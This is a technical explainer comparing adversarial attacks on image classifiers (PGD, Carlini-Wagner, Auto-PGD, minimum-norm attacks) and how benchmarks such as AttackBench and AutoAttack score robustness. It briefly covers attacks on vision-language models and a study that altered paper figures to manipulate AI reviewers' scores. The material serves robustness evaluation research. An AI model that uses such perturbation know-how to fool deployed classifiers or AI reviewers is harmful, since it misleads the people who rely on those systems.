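Every PGD step follows the source model's gradient, including any quirks that other models don't share. More steps can therefore make an example better at fooling the source model without making it better at fooling other models.

At a fixed perturbation size, the example with the highest confidence on the source model isn't always the one that transfers. The two-pixel classifiers show this with two perturbations of the original image, both with an L2 length of 0.47. One follows the first classifier's gradient and gives the wrong class a lead of 0.35 on that classifier. The other darkens both pixels equally and gives the wrong class a lead of 0.33. On the second classifier, the gradient perturbation fails because the correct class still leads by 0.04, while the equal darkening succeeds, with the wrong class leading by 0.03.

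Demontis and colleagues argue that complex source models have irregular loss surfaces, so an attack may settle in a local optimum that exists only in the source model. The example may then fail even on the same kind of model trained on different data. Simpler models have smoother losses and usually make better sources.

Liu and colleagues compared their many-step attack with a single step along the gradient, using perturbations of nearly equal size. The many-step attack fooled its source network on every image, while the single step failed on 1% to 5%. The single step transferred better, leaving other networks with an average accuracy of 17.6%, compared with 20.4% under the many-step attack. Most of this difference came from examples made on GoogLeNet. Without them, the averages were 16.6% and 17.3%.

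Those results and the CIFAR-10 results don't support a general rule that iteration harms transfer. PGD examples transferred far better than single-step examples between similar ordinary networks, and very slightly worse from an ordinary network to a PGD-trained one. This fits the idea that following the source network closely helps transfer when the target resembles it.

### Making fixed-budget attacks transfer better

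Later attacks keep PGD's budget and change how they compute each step, so that the perturbation depends less on one network's quirks:

- *Momentum* adds up the gradients from successive steps and uses the sign of the total. Components that keep changing direction cancel out, and persistent ones build up.
- *Input variation* computes the gradient on a randomly altered copy of the image, for example one that has been resized and padded.
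- *Translation-invariant attacks* blur the gradient before taking its sign, which approximates averaging the gradients of many slightly shifted copies.
- *Ensemble attacks* use several source networks at once, often by averaging their logits.

Using several source models matters most for targeted attacks. Liu and colleagues found that targeted examples made on a single ImageNet network almost never transferred with their chosen label, but a large proportion of those made on an ensemble did. Targeted transfer is harder because both models have to assign the example to the same one of a thousand classes, while any wrong class is enough for an untargeted attack. Their ensemble examples also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial image classifier whose model, training data and set of labels they didn't know.

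*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) combined momentum, input variation and blurring to attack four ordinary ImageNet networks. The resulting examples fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average, even though the attack had no information about those defences.

Published averages can overstate transfer when they include the source models. In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022), a momentum attack with input transformations has an average success rate of 94.8% over seven networks, four of which were the source models. On the other three, which were adversarially trained, the rates were 91.3%, 90.1% and 86.6%, an average of 89.3%. These rates are still high, but the networks are convolutional designs from around 2015 and 2016, so the results may not carry over to current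 models.

### Does anyone still use κ for transfer?

The momentum-based attacks have no confidence parameter. They maximize a loss that keeps growing with the model's error, within a fixed perturbation budget. The budget therefore largely controls how confident the misclassification is, as κ does in the Carlini-Wagner attack. Using the same budget for every method also keeps the perturbation size the same, which makes transfer rates easier to compare.

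A 2025 framework by Nafi and colleagues illustrates the change. It combines ten attacks, including several designed for transfer, and they test its examples on models that the attacker can't access. Yet they run the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ at 0, and only about 1% of examples transferred at that setting in the MNIST experiment with random targets. That experiment used the attack alone, so it doesn't predict how well the combination transfers, but it does mean that Carlini-Wagner probably contributes less to transfer than it could with a higher κ.

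Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, compute a new set of logits for each token they generate, so there is no single logit margin for κ to control. PGD is easier to adapt to these models because it needs only a loss. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) reports untargeted PGD attacks on two of them, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate before the attack but lost less accuracy under it, especially at larger perturbation budgets. Each attack used the gradients of the model under test, so these results don't show whether an image made on one model would fool the other. Testing each model on the other's adversarial images would be a simple way to find out.

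## How should results from the two attacks be compared?

Suppose a paper tests a defence in L-infinity and prints these results:

| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| PGD | 40% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% |

Carlini-Wagner looks like the stronger attack. But if PGD had a limit of 8/255 and Carlini-Wagner had none, two perfect attacks could produce exactly these figures. Take ten images that the model classifies correctly, with these smallest adversarial distances in units of 1/255:

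2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 10, 12, 14, 18, 25

PGD succeeds on 40% of the images because four of the distances are at most 8, while Carlini-Wagner succeeds on 100% because every image has an adversarial example at some distance. Neither attack missed an adversarial example that it could have found. PGD would also reach 100% with a limit of 25/255, and Carlini-Wagner would drop to 40% if the evaluator discarded every example with a perturbation larger than 8/255.

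Many papers print accuracy under attack instead, and the same results then read 60% and 0%.

### Labels that hide the difference

Recent papers still blur this distinction. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2025) tests classifiers that recognise attributes of an image, such as its digits, and combine them into an answer, such as the digits' sum. The main text lists a "2-norm CW attack", but the appendix calls it "2-norm-bounded" and plots accuracy against the bound. The original attack has no bound. An evaluator can add one by counting only the examples that fall within it, by clipping finished perturbations, or by projecting at every step. These methods can give different accuracies, and the word "bounded" doesn't specify which one was used.

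The two attacks also gave different estimates of robustness. On the five-digit task, L2 PGD with a bound of 11 cut an older model's accuracy to below 60%, while Chen and Zhao's model stayed above 80%. Under Carlini-Wagner, their model stayed close to 100% at every bound. This may be because the attacks stop at different points. Both target the prediction for a single digit. With κ at 0, Carlini-Wagner stops when the model only just misclassifies that digit, and the final sum, which depends on the probabilities for all five digits, may still be correct. PGD continues to the bound. If this is the reason, a larger bound wouldn't make the Carlini-Wagner attack more harmful, and the flat accuracy curve is weak evidence of robustness to larger changes.

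When Zhao, Khan and colleagues (2026) altered figures in scientific papers to make AI reviewers score the papers higher, L-infinity PGD raised the scores more than L2 Carlini-Wagner on all three models. Even so, their paper, *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?*, describes Carlini-Wagner as "succeeding where PGD-based methods may fail".

### From distances to a curve

The robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images whose distance is greater than ε. For the ten images above, counting gives:

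| Budget | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 4/255 | 80% |
| 8/255 | 60% |
| 12/255 | 30% |
| 16/255 | 20% |
| 25/255 | 0% |

A single run of a minimum-norm attack therefore gives the whole curve, whereas PGD needs a new run for every point. The curve also gives the usual summaries, since it crosses 50% at the median distance (9.5/255) and the area under it equals the mean distance (10.6/255).

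Images that the model already misclassifies belong in the list with a distance of zero. Otherwise the curve starts at 100% whatever the model's normal accuracy. Images on which the attack failed also belong in the list, with an infinite distance, so that they count as robust at every budget. The mean is then infinite, but the median is still finite as long as fewer than half of the attacks fail.

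The distances a real attack finds are upper bounds on the true minimum distances, so the curve is too high wherever the attack missed the closest adversarial example. If Carlini-Wagner finds an example at 9/255 for the image whose true distance is 7/255, that image wrongly counts as robust at 8/255.

### From PGD to distances

One PGD run shows only whether the attack succeeds on each image within a given budget. To get a distance, the evaluator has to repeat the attack with different budgets. Cinà and colleagues do this with ten runs per image. In L-infinity they start at 1/255, then double the budget after each failure or halve it after each success until they have one of each. They use the remaining runs to repeatedly halve the interval between those two budgets.

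For the image with a distance of 9/255, a perfect PGD fails at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 (in units of 1/255), succeeds at 16, 12, 10 and 9, then fails at 8.5 and 8.75, so the search returns 9/255. The search relies on the attack succeeding at every budget above the smallest one that works. This is true of a perfect attack but not always of real PGD, because its step size may suit one budget and not another.

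Neither conversion changes the norm, so a list of L2 distances gives an L2 curve. For the reasons given earlier, that curve can't replace an L-infinity curve.

Once both attacks have results in the same norm on the same images, combining them is usually more useful than ranking them. An image should count as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose that four out of ten images have adversarial examples within 8/255, and that PGD misses one of the four while Carlini-Wagner misses a different one. Each attack then succeeds on 30% of the images, but together they succeed on 40%.

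### AttackBench

AttackBench measures both kinds of attack on one scale. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations and allowed each one 2,000 passes through the model per image. Each step of a simple attack uses a forward pass to compute the logits and a backward pass to compute the gradient, so the attack gets about 1,000 steps. Fixed-budget attacks must divide these steps among the ten runs of the search over ε, which leaves about 100 steps per run.

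The benchmark leaves the attacks' code unchanged and wraps the model in a counter that tracks passes and stores the closest adversarial example found so far. When an attack has used up its passes, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can't make further progress.

For each image, the benchmark takes the smallest distance that any of the attacks found. These distances give a best-known curve, which reaches zero at some budget ε₀. The score of an attack, which Cinà and colleagues call its optimality, is

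(a · ε₀ − A) / (a · ε₀ − A*)

where a is the model's accuracy on unaltered images, A is the area under the attack's own curve from 0 to ε₀, and A* is the area under the best-known curve. An attack that matches the best distance on every image scores 100%. One that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0.

If the ten distances above are the best known, then ε₀ is 25 and A* is 10.6. An attack whose distances are all 20% too large has an area of 12.2 and scores 89%.

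The score is sensitive to the most robust image, because that image sets ε₀. If the last distance were 100 instead of 25, the same attack would score 98%. An attack could also fail on that last image and still score 100%. Attacks that score close to 100% can therefore differ meaningfully in the distances they find. Nobody knows how far the best-known distances are from the true ones.

### How the two families scored

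These are the five best attacks on CIFAR-10, averaged over five networks:

| Place | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DDN, 92.9 | Auto-PGD (targeted), 97.6 |
| 2 | Auto-PGD, 92.9 | Auto-PGD, 97.5 |
| 3 | Auto-PGD (targeted), 92.2 | Iterated sign method, 94.6 |
| 4 | PDGD, 91.7 | PGD, 93.2 |
| 5 | FMN, 90.8 | PDPGD, 90.8 |

The four best L-infinity attacks all come from the PGD family, although the benchmark tested them on finding the smallest change, which they were not designed to do. The targeted version of Auto-PGD tries several wrong classes and keeps the best result.

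Carlini-Wagner did badly in L-infinity. In the benchmark's summary, the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) succeeded on 86.2% of images with no limit on perturbation size and scored 62.5, just below the 62.9 of the single-step fast gradient sign method. The version in the AdvLib library succeeded on 99.1% of images on average but scored only 63.0, and its scores varied widely between networks. On one adversarially trained network it fooled the model on every image but scored 0.6, because nearly all of its perturbations were far too large, while on another it scored 94.9 with the same success rate.

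These scores measure Carlini-Wagner with a small fraction of its usual computation. Carlini's own L2 script takes up to 90,000 steps by default, but Cinà and colleagues cut the steps so that the whole search for c fit within 2,000 passes. ART's code also computes the gradients of the two logits separately, which takes two backward passes per step instead of one. So the benchmark is good evidence that these L-infinity implementations perform poorly when limited to 2,000 passes. It is much weaker evidence about the attack with a full search, since Carlini and Wagner's own L-infinity attack beat the iterated sign method in five of six comparisons.

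The L2 attack held up better under the same cut. The appendix has results for five implementations, shown here with the best L2 attack for comparison:

| Implementation | Mean success | Mean score | Score, undefended network | Success, k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.6% | 81.8 | 96.0 | 94.8% |
| Foolbox | 99.8% | 78.6 | 95.8 | 99.3% |
| CleverHans | 87.1% | 78.3 | 95.5 | 59.8% |
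| ART | 73.7% | 69.4 | 84.8 | 36.9% |
| Torchattacks | 79.5% | 64.8 | 65.3 | 51.4% |
| DDN (Foolbox) | 100% | 92.9 | 98.0 | 100% |

On the undefended network, three of the five versions came within about three points of DDN. They fell behind mainly on defended networks, such as the k-winners-take-all network, which masks its gradients. ART's 36.9% success rate there includes the 34.5% of images that the model gets wrong without any attack, so the attack itself added only 2.4 points.

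Some scores in the appendix by Cinà and colleagues don't match their formula. One version of Auto-PGD made a single forward pass per image on the undefended network and no backward passes, so its only successes can be the 5.2% of images that the network already got wrong. Its score should be 0, but the appendix gives 66.2. Scores for implementations that often fail, including ART's 62.5 in L-infinity, are therefore doubtful. Scores for attacks that nearly always succeed are probably more reliable.

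The choice of library can matter more than the choice of attack. On ImageNet under the L-infinity norm, AdvLib's version of Auto-PGD scored 97.0, while the original Auto-PGD code scored 39.1. Cinà and colleagues noticed that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default, while the runs with the original code used cross-entropy.

### Faster ways to find the smallest change

Four newer minimum-norm attacks avoid Carlini-Wagner's repeated searches for c.

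*DDN* (decoupled direction and norm), by Rony and colleagues, is an L2 attack with no penalty weight. At each step it follows the gradient and then rescales the perturbation to a chosen length. It shortens that length by a small percentage if the image is currently adversarial and lengthens it otherwise. On the two-pixel classifier, starting at a length of 1 and changing it by 5% each time, the attack crosses the class boundary at the 18th reduction, from 0.418 to 0.397. It then moves back and forth across the true distance of 0.4, always in the right direction because this classifier's gradient points the same way everywhere. The search for c needed nine separate runs on the same problem.

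*FMN* (fast minimum-norm) also adjusts the permitted size during a single run, but it works in L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity. Until it finds its first adversarial example, it estimates the distance to the boundary by treating the model as linear, which gives the exact distance for the two-pixel classifier.

*ALMA* keeps a penalty on correct classification, as Carlini-Wagner does, but updates the penalty's weight during the search. The weight rises while the model still classifies the image correctly and falls once it misclassifies it, so the attack doesn't have to restart from the original image for each new weight.

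*PDPGD* (primal-dual proximal gradient descent) likewise updates the perturbation and the weight together. It handles the norm with a separate shrinking step instead of a gradient. For the L-infinity norm, this step shrinks all of the largest changes at once, which avoids the oscillation that Carlini and Wagner worked around with their threshold τ. PDGD, fourth in the L2 column above, is the version without the shrinking step.

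A fixed-budget attack can use the same idea. Scionis and colleagues built a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD that adjusts its budget for each image as it runs. The budget shrinks towards the size of the best perturbation so far after a success and grows after a failure. One run replaces the ten runs of the search over ε.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed as a standard test at a fixed budget, combines four attacks:

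- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy
- Auto-PGD with the DLR loss
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack
- the Square Attack

AutoAttack routinely applies the first conversion to FAB, one of its four attacks, by counting FAB's examples only if they lie within ε. The four do not include Carlini-Wagner.

AutoAttack runs its attacks one after another, each only on the images on which the earlier ones failed, so the number of passes depends on the model. In L-infinity tests by Scionis and colleagues, it averaged 192 passes per image on a network that it broke almost at once, and nearly 6,700 on one of the most robust.

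RobustBench ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack at one budget per norm. This makes the entries easy to compare, but it shows only one point on each model's curve of accuracy against budget.

### Ensembles that produce whole curves

Scionis and colleagues propose replacing that point with a curve, which they compute with an ensemble of minimum-norm attacks. The attacks they choose from include DDN, FMN, ALMA, PDPGD and the converted Auto-PGD, but not Carlini-Wagner. Their procedure starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds the attack, restart or extra steps that most improve the AttackBench score per pass. It stops after a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. They built the ensembles on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others.

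The procedure left DDN, the best L2 attack in AttackBench, out of the L2 ensembles and chose ALMA, PDGD and the converted Auto-PGD instead. The best individual attack can add little to an ensemble if the other attacks already find the same examples.

The table shows on how many of the 13 test networks the 12,000-pass ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack:

| Norm | Score over the whole curve | Robust accuracy at the standard budget | Mean advantage at the standard budget |
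|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points |
| L2 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points |
| L-infinity | 10 | 5 | −0.2 points |

In L2, the ensemble is sometimes substantially stronger than AutoAttack. On one ImageNet network, it reduced accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack. But in L-infinity at the standard budget, AutoAttack was usually a little stronger and used fewer passes.

Comparing whole curves is less direct because AutoAttack doesn't produce one. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets for each network and joined the points with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below those lines, AutoAttack looks slightly weaker than it is. The average scores in L-infinity are about a third of a point apart (99.6 for the ensemble and 99.2 for AutoAttack), so the straight lines could account for part of the ensemble's lead there. For someone who wants a curve, though, the ensemble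 is clearly more practical than ten runs of AutoAttack.

### Rankings that change with the budget

Two models' curves can cross, so which model looks better depends on the budget. On CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack at the standard L2 budget of 0.5, model C19 kept 71.1% accuracy and model C9 kept 58.9%, but C9 overtakes C19 at larger budgets. Scionis and colleagues also score each model by the area under its curve, as a percentage of the area under an ideal curve that uses the most robust model for each image. C9 scores slightly higher, at 60.4% against 59.5%.

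The same happens near the top of the L-infinity ranking. At 8/255, C4 and C19 tied for first under AutoAttack with 67.8%, and C6 had 66.5%. Over the whole curve, C6 led with 87.7, against 83.8 for C4 and 83.7 for C19.

Scionis and colleagues recomputed AutoAttack's ranking at ten budgets. In L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places, and in L-infinity all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. Some of this movement probably means little, because at a very large budget most models have almost no accuracy left and a handful of images can decide the order. The crossing between C9 and C19 is more serious because it reverses a gap of 12 points.

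An area score still involves a choice of budgets, and that choice is the same for everyone. The score gives equal weight to every budget up to the point where the ideal curve reaches zero, including budgets that allow changes large enough for a person to notice. If a designer only cares about changes of up to 8/255, C4's small lead in that range is more relevant than C6's advantage at larger budgets.

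Curves also let an evaluator stop early. More passes can only lower a curve, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 passes lies below an old model's curve after 12,000, Scionis and colleagues would reject the new model without further tests. This avoids two thirds of the passes. The comparison doesn't prove that the old model is more robust, because its curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it further.

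### Which attack for which purpose

| Purpose | First choice | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | PGD with a few steps | Norm, ε, step size, number of steps |
| Testing a stated limit | AutoAttack, then attacks adapted to the defence | Robust accuracy, accuracy without an attack, norm, ε, number of images |
| Measuring distance | A recent minimum-norm attack, or Auto-PGD with a search over ε | Median and full curve, norm, number of failures, passes per image |
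| Checking a new defence | Both kinds of attack, and one without gradients | Result of each attack, result of all combined, success with no limit |

Adversarial training needs a new adversarial example each time it uses an image, so a Carlini-Wagner search with tens of thousands of steps is too slow. With κ at 0, the attack also produces the wrong kind of example, because its images lie on the class boundary and training needs images with the highest loss within the perturbation budget.

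AutoAttack is useful for testing a claim about a stated limit because its settings are fixed, so an evaluator can't weaken it by accident or tune it in the defence's favour. But it also can't adapt to an unusual defence, so it should be the first test and not the only one. The report should include the number of images because it limits the precision. A robust accuracy of 60% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is larger than many gaps between neighbouring models in a ranking.

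Carlini-Wagner is no longer the obvious choice for measuring distances. Its L2 version is still reasonable on ordinary networks if the evaluator has enough compute for the full search, and its results can be compared with distances that other researchers measured with the same attack. It is also the natural choice when the evaluator needs a set lead in logits, for example to get past a detector. The report should then include κ, the starting value of c, and the number of searches and steps.

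A new defence should be tested with both kinds of attack, partly because a disagreement between them can reveal a failed search. Suppose PGD leaves 90% accuracy at an L-infinity limit of 8/255, and the distances from a minimum-norm attack give 60% at the same limit. Then PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 30% of the images, and the evaluator already has those examples. Starting PGD from them, or computing its loss on them, can help show whether the gradients, the loss or the step size caused the failure. Scionis and colleagues warn that their pool of attacks can't properly test defences that mask gradients, because every attack in it relies on gradients. Even if both kinds of attack give 90%, a gradient-free attack such as Square is still needed to check that they haven't failed for the same reason.
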